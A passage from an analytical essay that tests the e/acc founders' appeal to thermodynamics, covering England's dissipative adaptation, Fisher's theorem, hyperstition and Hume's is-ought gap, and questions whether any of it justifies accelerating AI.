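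A self-replicator is the more promising case for e/acc, because each copy can absorb more energy and make further copies. Perunov and colleagues expect such a system to become better at causing dissipation over time. But they present the replicator and the wine glass as two possible results of the same mechanism, and which one occurs depends on the details of the system.

Kachman, Owen and England (2017), in *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*, tested the idea on a toy chemical mixture. Particles jostled at random and reacted with one another while a periodic force shook them. Structures emerged whose natural frequency matched that of the force, and the extra work they absorbed was key to their stability. This is good evidence that the mechanism can operate, but the mixture was deliberately simple, so it doesn't show how often real chemistry behaves this way.

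England also reinterprets several experiments by other groups:

- Silver nanoparticles under a laser gathered into clumps 50–100 nanometres across. The light they absorbed best shifted towards the laser's wavelength of 1,064 nanometres.
- Forty conducting beads in oil, under a high-voltage electrode, moved from a random arrangement to branching chains that dissipated energy faster.
- Shaking a solution for days helped one kind of self-copying fibre to compete with a kind that normally grows faster. The favoured fibres snapped more easily, and each break exposed new ends to grow from.

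England describes the silver result as tentative support, and that seems right for all three results. The beads resemble the silver chains of Han and colleagues, where self-assembly raised dissipation because the source held the voltage fixed. The fibres may show something closer to ordinary natural selection, since they copy themselves and compete for material. None of the three comparisons provides the reversal term, so the results fit England's account but don't rule out a more specific explanation in each case.

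### When more dissipation does not help

Even if driven matter does adapt to dissipate more energy, it might not become better at anything else. Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, looked for cases where efficiency does not rise with dissipation. One is kinesin, a protein that carries cargo along tracks inside cells and is powered by the molecule ATP. In a model fitted to experimental data, they raised the ATP concentration from 1 to 10 millimoles per litre. Dissipation rose throughout, but the motor's efficiency peaked at about 3.5 millimoles per litre and then fell.

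They found the same pattern in a model chemical clock, which kept time most regularly at an intermediate rate of dissipation. In a third model, a cell's senses adjusted to a steady stimulus most accurately at an intermediate rate too.

Their explanation treats the rate at which a system jumps between states as the product of two factors. One depends on the entropy the jump produces and favours the forward jump over its reversal. The other is the same in both directions and measures how open the route is. Entropy production alone does not determine this second factor, which can decide what happens far from equilibrium. Changing it can even reverse the direction in which myosin V, another motor protein, walks.

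Baiesi and Maes also describe a particle that a force pushes through obstacles, which trap it more as the force grows. In one version of their formula, the particle's average speed is proportional to (1 − e^(−E))/E, where E is the energy, in units of kT, that each forward step dissipates. As E rises from 1 to 10, the speed falls to about a sixth of its initial value, while entropy production rises by 58%.

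These models do not refute England's formula, because they concern how well a system works and the formula concerns which state it reaches. They do undermine the founders' inference that more dissipation leads to more capable life. As Baiesi and Maes suggest, natural selection may well have tuned kinesin to the middle of its range. If so, it favoured efficiency over heat dissipation.

Physicists still disagree about how much dissipation can explain. *What is nonequilibrium?* (2026) accepts that life needs dissipation, since birds, for example, could not fly without it, but attributes much of what happens far from equilibrium to which routes are open to a system. Segal (2026), in *A Formal Physical Framework for the Origin of Life*, is closer to the founders' view. He argues that matter is biased towards histories with more total dissipation, and that this bias helped life to begin. The Crooks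 relation alone does not imply this bias, so Segal adds a theory of how likely whole histories are, and his conclusion applies only where that theory holds.

### A tree, a planet and the universe

In the LessWrong essay on dissipative adaptation, the author accepts England's derivation and asks whether the theory can predict life at larger scales. The first example is a tree on dark soil. The tree captures sunlight and eventually turns it all into heat, but bare soil does the same more directly, so the author finds no advantage for the tree.

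This is roughly right, though the colour of the ground matters. Suppose each square metre receives 200 watts of sunlight and gives it off as heat at 290 kelvin. Ignoring the small amount of entropy that arrives with the light:

| Surface | Share of sunlight reflected | Entropy production (W/K per m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Dark soil | 10% | 0.62 |
| Tree | 15% | 0.59 |
| Pale sand | 35% | 0.45 |

By these figures, a tree produces more entropy than sand and less than dark soil. Yet seeds grow readily in dark soil and poorly in sand, the opposite of what we would expect if plants tended to grow where they increase entropy production.

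The essay then argues, less convincingly, that a seed is more likely to rot than to sprout because rotting looks easier to reverse. A healthy seed in good soil usually sprouts, and nobody can judge by intuition which of two extremely improbable reversals is more likely. The essay's comparison of steady rates also tests the founders' reading more than it tests England's theory, in which steady dissipation cancels out.

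The Earth is a similar case on a larger scale. It absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its surface, and has to radiate nearly all of this back to space whether or not anything lives on it. The essay compares it with Mercury, which is lifeless and much smaller but receives a similar total amount of sunlight because it is closer to the Sun. The essay assumes the Earth radiates at its surface temperature of 288 kelvin, but most of the radiation leaves from high in the cold atmosphere, and the effective temperature is about 255 kelvin. Correcting this raises the estimate of the Earth's entropy production by roughly an eighth, with or without life, so it doesn't undermine the essay's argument.

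A defender of e/acc can fairly reply that life can change the total. Forests and plankton alter how much sunlight a planet reflects, and a technological species can release energy that would otherwise stay stored. Burning coal only releases solar energy that plants stored long ago, but nuclear reactors release energy that would mostly have stayed in uranium for billions of years. A more advanced civilisation could surround the Sun with collectors. These would absorb sunlight that now escapes into space and emit the energy as heat at perhaps 290 kelvin, which would carry about 20 times as much entropy as the sunlight.

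The reply shows that life *can* raise dissipation, and for a civilisation around the Sun the increase would be huge. So far the effect is small. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, roughly a six-thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. A change in cloud or ice cover could easily outweigh that, and a lifeless planet with a black surface would absorb more sunlight than the living Earth does. More importantly, a future is not likely just because it would be highly dissipative. A trillion replicators would also have produced more entropy, but they were out of reach.

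England's theory does not cover the universe as a whole, which is not a driven system and can only run down towards equilibrium. The essay adds that a world that falls into a lifeless state may never leave it in the time available, however much more a living state would dissipate. As evidence it uses the odds against two bacteria merging back into one, which by England's reasoning are worse than one in e raised to the power of 50 billion. This example gives the claim only limited support, because life on Earth arose from lifeless matter by a different route, which did not require any organism's death to run in reverse.

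Parts of the universe are driven, including every pond in sunlight, and England's formula could in principle apply to such a pond. But a chemist who wanted to use it to predict whether the pond will produce life would need the reversal term, which depends on the rates of all the reactions that can happen there. Perunov and colleagues acknowledge that with so much information, one may as well "run a fully detailed microscopic simulation and just see what happens".

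## From a physical tendency to a case for faster AI

Even if driven matter did tend to capture and dissipate ever more energy, as the first premise claims, the founders would still need to get from that tendency to a policy on AI. They would have to say what people should maximise, why fast and lightly regulated AI would achieve it, and why anyone should want it.

### Competing goals

Life would be a poor way to produce entropy if entropy were the goal. *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe* (Egan and Lineweaver, 2010) puts the entropy of all the supermassive black holes in the observable universe at about 3 × 10¹⁰⁴, in units of Boltzmann's constant, and that of all the stars at about 10⁸¹. A civilisation that surrounded the Sun with collectors and used all its light for the Sun's remaining five billion years would produce roughly 2 × 10⁶⁴ of the same units. Dropping the Sun into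 the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way would produce about 9 × 10⁸³, because a black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass. That is more than ten billion billion times as much, and no life would have to remain afterwards.

In MLStreetTalk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024), a three-hour debate, Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, pressed Verdon on what e/acc is trying to maximise. Verdon said it was free energy, not entropy. Leahy asked whether e/acc should then want to collapse the false vacuum. Some physicists suspect that empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state. If so, a collapse to a lower state would spread at nearly the speed of light, releasing vast amounts of energy and destroying everything in its path. This example is a stronger objection to maximising dissipation than to Verdon's answer, because nobody would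 be left to use the energy.

But "maximising free energy" is ambiguous too. Verdon clearly means capturing energy and spending it on growth, though the phrase could also mean holding as much free energy as possible. A civilisation with that second goal would use very little, since uranium, for example, keeps its free energy for as long as it stays in the ground. Verdon told Manifold that maximising intelligence, knowledge and free-energy capture all follow from one metric, which for a civilisation is the Kardashev scale. He also wants to maximise civilisation's "coherence time", or how long it lasts.

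These goals can conflict. Imagine two civilisations that each have 100 units of fuel. One burns it in 2 years and the other in 100. If each unit of fuel produces one unit of entropy, and one unit a year keeps one unit of intelligence running, they compare as follows:

| Goal | Fuel burned in 2 years | Fuel burned in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use per year | 50 | 1 |
| Intelligence running at any one time | 50 | 1 |
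| Total entropy produced | 100 | 100 |
| Coherence time (years) | 2 | 100 |

The Kardashev scale favours the first civilisation, coherence time favours the second, and total entropy does not distinguish between them.

Verdon could reply that fuel supplies are not fixed. A civilisation with more energy and intelligence can find new sources, as humanity did with coal, oil and uranium, and so last longer. This is often true, but it makes energy use a means to survival, and using more energy may not lead to survival. The fast civilisation has two years to find more fuel. Whether it should take that risk depends on how likely it is to succeed, which can't be worked out from a general tendency towards dissipation.

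Verdon also told the Lex Fridman Podcast that energy is a measure of progress that "cannot be gamed", unlike pleasure, which people could maximise by scrolling TikTok forever, or GDP, whose unit changes in value. He is right that the joule is a fixed unit, but people can still increase energy use pointlessly. A government that wanted a higher score could run electric heaters in the desert, which would achieve as little as endless scrolling.

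### Fisher's theorem and free markets

The founders use biology to argue for free markets. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* cites the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the British statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In the founders' version, the average fitness of any collection of organisms changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. They conclude that societies should keep variance high, so they object to heavy regulation.

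Fisher's actual theorem is narrower. It equates the rate at which natural selection raises average fitness, by changing how common individual genes are, with the *additive genetic* variance in fitness, which is the part that comes from the genes' separate effects. The American geneticist George Price explained in 1972 that this is only part of the total change in average fitness. Fisher treated environmental changes separately, including the crowding that successful organisms cause, and these changes can cancel the whole gain, so the theorem doesn't imply that average fitness will rise.

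The founders also leave out that selection uses up the variance it depends on. Suppose two strains of bacteria are equally common, and in each generation a cell of one strain leaves one descendant while a cell of the other leaves two. Average fitness is 1.5. In the next generation the faster strain makes up two thirds of the population, and the average rises to 1.67. After ten generations the faster strain makes up 99.9%, so there is almost no variance left and average fitness barely rises. If markets work the same way, unrestrained competition may end in a monopoly, and somebody who valued variance would have a reason to support antitrust law. Verdon fears that a few companies and governments will monopolise AI.

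Less variance can also be harmless. If we add a third strain, equally common at the start, whose cells leave no descendants, the variance rises from 0.25 to 0.67, but the next generation is the same as before. Removing that strain in advance would therefore lower the variance without changing the next generation.

Steve Hsu made a similar point to Verdon on Manifold. He said people worried about AI would accept as much variance as possible so long as the risk of disaster stayed very low. Verdon answered that this is impossible because disruptive innovations also come from the extremes. He is right that some rules would stop both disasters and innovations, but a rule that laboratories must keep dangerous viruses from escaping prevents many deaths and few inventions.

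The founders' better reply is that regulators cannot tell in advance which variants will fail. *Notes* argues that officials see only part of what is happening, rely on crude models, and can bring down the whole system when they make mistakes. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar case for markets in 1945. This is a serious argument, but it is about the limits of regulators' knowledge and does not depend on matter having a tendency to dissipate energy.

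It also assumes that failures are survivable. When a company goes bankrupt, other companies carry on and can learn from its failure. Verdon acknowledged a limit to this when he told Manifold that selection cannot operate on whole countries, because it would be "devastating for people in that country". This reasoning applies even more strongly to a technology that might endanger every country at once, because there might be nobody left to learn from the mistake. Verdon and his opponents disagree mainly about whether AI is such a technology, and Fisher's theorem has no bearing on that question.

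By 2026 Verdon's position on regulation had softened a little. He said he used to favour pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance is important, and that light rules for AI might be acceptable, comparable to the single interest rate that the US Federal Reserve sets. He prefers no regulation until people understand the technology better. He also said he had deliberately taken the position opposite to the prevailing one to shift opinion. This is a normal political tactic, but it means that e/acc's advice depends on a judgement about how cautious society currently is. In a reckless society, someone seeking the same balance would argue for slowing down.

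### Fast AI, slow AI and mindless replicators

None of the founders' writings or interviews contains a calculation that ranks fast AI above slow AI. England's formula could not provide one without the reversal terms, which nobody knows for a civilisation. A tendency towards more dissipation does not provide a ranking by itself either, because a civilisation that builds advanced AI in 2130 fits the tendency as well as one that builds it in 2030.

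Rough arithmetic suggests that caution would serve Verdon's goals better than speed. The Sun will shine for about another five billion years, so a ten-year delay in capturing its light would lose about two billionths of the total. The delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than two in a billion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and concluded that people who care about the very long run should put safety far ahead of speed.

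Verdon replies that delay has its own dangers. He told Manifold that a stagnant civilisation might lack the technology to deflect an asteroid. This is true over long periods, but an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs arrives about once in 100 million years, so the risk in any decade is about one in ten million. His more substantial worry is that enforcing a pause would require a world government with control over every powerful computer, and that such a government would attract people who want power and become a permanent tyranny.

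That danger deserves weight, though a pause need not be so extreme. Verdon predicts that the tyranny would stagnate and eventually perish, but he also said he would rather die than let it happen. This suggests that he values freedom for itself and not just as a way of making civilisation last. Most people would agree with him, but nothing in thermodynamics makes a free society better than a dictatorship that lasts and uses a lot of energy.

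The physics also gives little basis for distinguishing a humane civilisation from a mindless replicator. On England's figures, an *E. coli* cell dividing every 20 minutes gives off roughly 1,000 watts of heat per kilogram. A resting adult gives off about 1.4. Bacteria therefore rank far above people by the standard Verdon used to compare people with rocks.

A defender can fairly object that bacteria have little potential because they will never build a reactor or a rocket. But self-copying machines might build both, and they could cover the Sun with collectors without anyone being conscious. *Notes* dismisses this worry in one line, claiming that "zombie" intelligences would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage to conscious ones. The founders give no reason for this. England's formula contains no term for consciousness, and if consciousness uses energy without improving performance,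 the zombies would have the advantage.

### Laws, trends and hyperstition

Verdon often presents growth as inescapable. He told Fridman that people who don't believe in gravity still have to obey it, and that thermodynamics is "there whether we like it or not". In 2026 he said that nobody has the power to stop progress. If progress will happen anyway, it doesn't need a movement to promote it. If it depends on what people choose, physics does not determine the outcome, and the movement has to persuade people that its preferred future is worth choosing.

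Discussing this kind of reasoning in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a law holds everywhere and always, while a trend holds only as long as certain conditions do. Population growth is a trend, which may last for centuries and then reverse within a decade because the conditions behind it have changed. Growth in human energy use over the past two centuries is also a trend, and it depended on fossil fuels, peace between major powers and much else. Calling it a law hides the conditions people need to check before relying on it to continue.

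Popper also noticed that people who believe in historical inevitability still find a role for themselves, which is to ease the arrival of a future they think will come regardless. Verdon made a similar argument in an interview with Manifold, saying that since people can't stop progress, they can at least decide not to "cause unnecessary suffering on the way there". This aim is coherent, but it supports a gentle transition, which may or may not be a fast one. It is also hard to reconcile with his complaint in the same interview that suffering is not objective from the standpoint of physics.

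His main reply is less fatalistic. He told Fridman that growth is a statistical tendency and that "we're not on stiff rails". On this view, beliefs help decide which future comes about. He calls this process hyperstition, a term from Nick Land's circle for ideas that help bring about what they describe. In *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos (2024)*, a live discussion on X, he said the movement's purpose was to engineer a viral culture of optimism that would bring about growth in this way. He can therefore campaign for an outcome he already thinks likely without contradiction, just as a doctor can expect a patient to recover and still prescribe medicine that makes recovery likelier.

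Some beliefs do help make themselves true. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, and few people would found a company without believing in it. Verdon told Manifold that he would never have started Extropic if he had not been an optimist. He also argues that people who warned about superhuman AI described it so vividly that company leaders decided to build it, which is at least plausible.

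Other beliefs have the opposite effect. Engineers who believe that a bridge is unsafe repair it, and fear of the "millennium bug" led companies to fix their software before the year 2000. Verdon's theory needs some way to tell when a warning prevents a disaster and when it causes one, and he doesn't offer any. He tells people afraid of AI that disaster becomes much less likely if they stop thinking about it, but engineers who stopped thinking about an unsafe bridge would leave it unrepaired.

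Hyperstition also weakens the appeal to physics. If pessimism can stop civilisation from growing, growth is not inevitable. If optimism works by being believed, it would work equally well for a movement that wanted a slower and more careful future.

### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume described the is–ought gap in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he observed that writers on morality tend to move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step. Facts matter to moral arguments, but a conclusion about what to do also needs a premise about what is good. For example, the fact that grapes are edible gives someone a reason to eat them only if they want to eat.

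The English biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, applied the point to evolution in his lecture *Evolution and Ethics* (1893). He accepted the science but pointed out that the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist does. He concluded that ethical progress depends on combating the "cosmic process", not on imitating it. An e/acc supporter could answer that cooperation evolved too, and Verdon does argue that markets turn self-interest into a kind of altruism. But choosing to encourage cooperation over theft, when both are natural, already requires a moral standard.

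Wilhelm Ostwald, a German chemist and Nobel laureate, had already drawn a rule for all human conduct from thermodynamics. He reasoned that free energy is precious because nobody can recover it once it has dissipated, so in *Der energetische Imperativ* (1912) he told people to put energy to use and not waste it. He started from the same second law as the founders of e/acc, yet he told people to avoid the dissipation that *Notes* calls thermodynamically "more optimal". He is closer to Verdon's later views, because he wanted people to use energy, not hoard it, and would surely have admired a chip that does more computation per watt. But the two men agree here because both value efficiency, and the second law does not require anyone to value it.

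The sociologist Max Weber had already attacked Ostwald's programme in 1909, in a review of an earlier book. He accused Ostwald of passing off value judgements as results of natural science, and argued that energy was a poor guide to economic progress. Cloth from a power loom might well take more energy to make than handwoven cloth if the coal was counted, but the power loom replaced the hand loom because its cloth was cheaper. Weber's criticism applies almost unchanged to e/acc, since people want the cloth and pay for the energy only to get it.

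Verdon has given two answers to the is–ought objection. In a thread on X, he wrote that one can derive what ought to be from thermodynamics if "ought" means what is probable. He admitted that he was deliberately confusing two meanings of the word, but argued that selection brings them together. In his account, people get their values from their culture, cultures compete, and the values that survive will be those that help their holders grow.

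This could explain why some values are common, but not why they are right. Slavery, for example, survived for thousands of years in powerful and expanding societies. The prediction is also doubtful, because values can spread by persuasion while the people who hold them dwindle, as the low birth rates of many rich countries suggest. And if the people who want to slow AI down won over the public and kept its support, selection would favour their values, and by Verdon's reasoning those values would be right.

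Verdon's slogan "accelerate or die" is a more practical version of the same thought. It doesn't need to bridge Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", since most people already want to live. But it is too strong as a claim about nature, because horseshoe crabs have changed little in over 400 million years. Among rival countries, though, whoever slows down may lose. That is an argument about arms races, and the usual response is to ask whether the rivals could agree to slow down together. Verdon thinks China and the United States would both cheat on such an agreement.

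Verdon's other answer is his statement to Fridman that the process which produced humanity "is good and we should keep it going". Combined with the factual claim that fast, lightly regulated AI would keep the process going, this closes Hume's gap and makes the argument valid. But it is a value judgement, and Verdon sometimes presents it as a discovery. He told Manifold that criticising e/acc for neglecting human concerns is like yelling at Galileo for putting the Sun at the centre. Galileo could point to the phases of Venus, which anyone with a telescope could check, but no observation shows that a civilisation's lifespan matters more than the happiness of its people.

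Verdon did give Fridman reasons for the judgement. He said people have a responsibility to extend life beyond the Earth because thermodynamic adaptation "brought us here" and may yet create beauty that nobody can imagine. The hope of future beauty is a good reason to want civilisation to survive and flourish, and many of his opponents share that hope. The appeal to origins is weaker, because the same process also produced smallpox, which people were right to eradicate.
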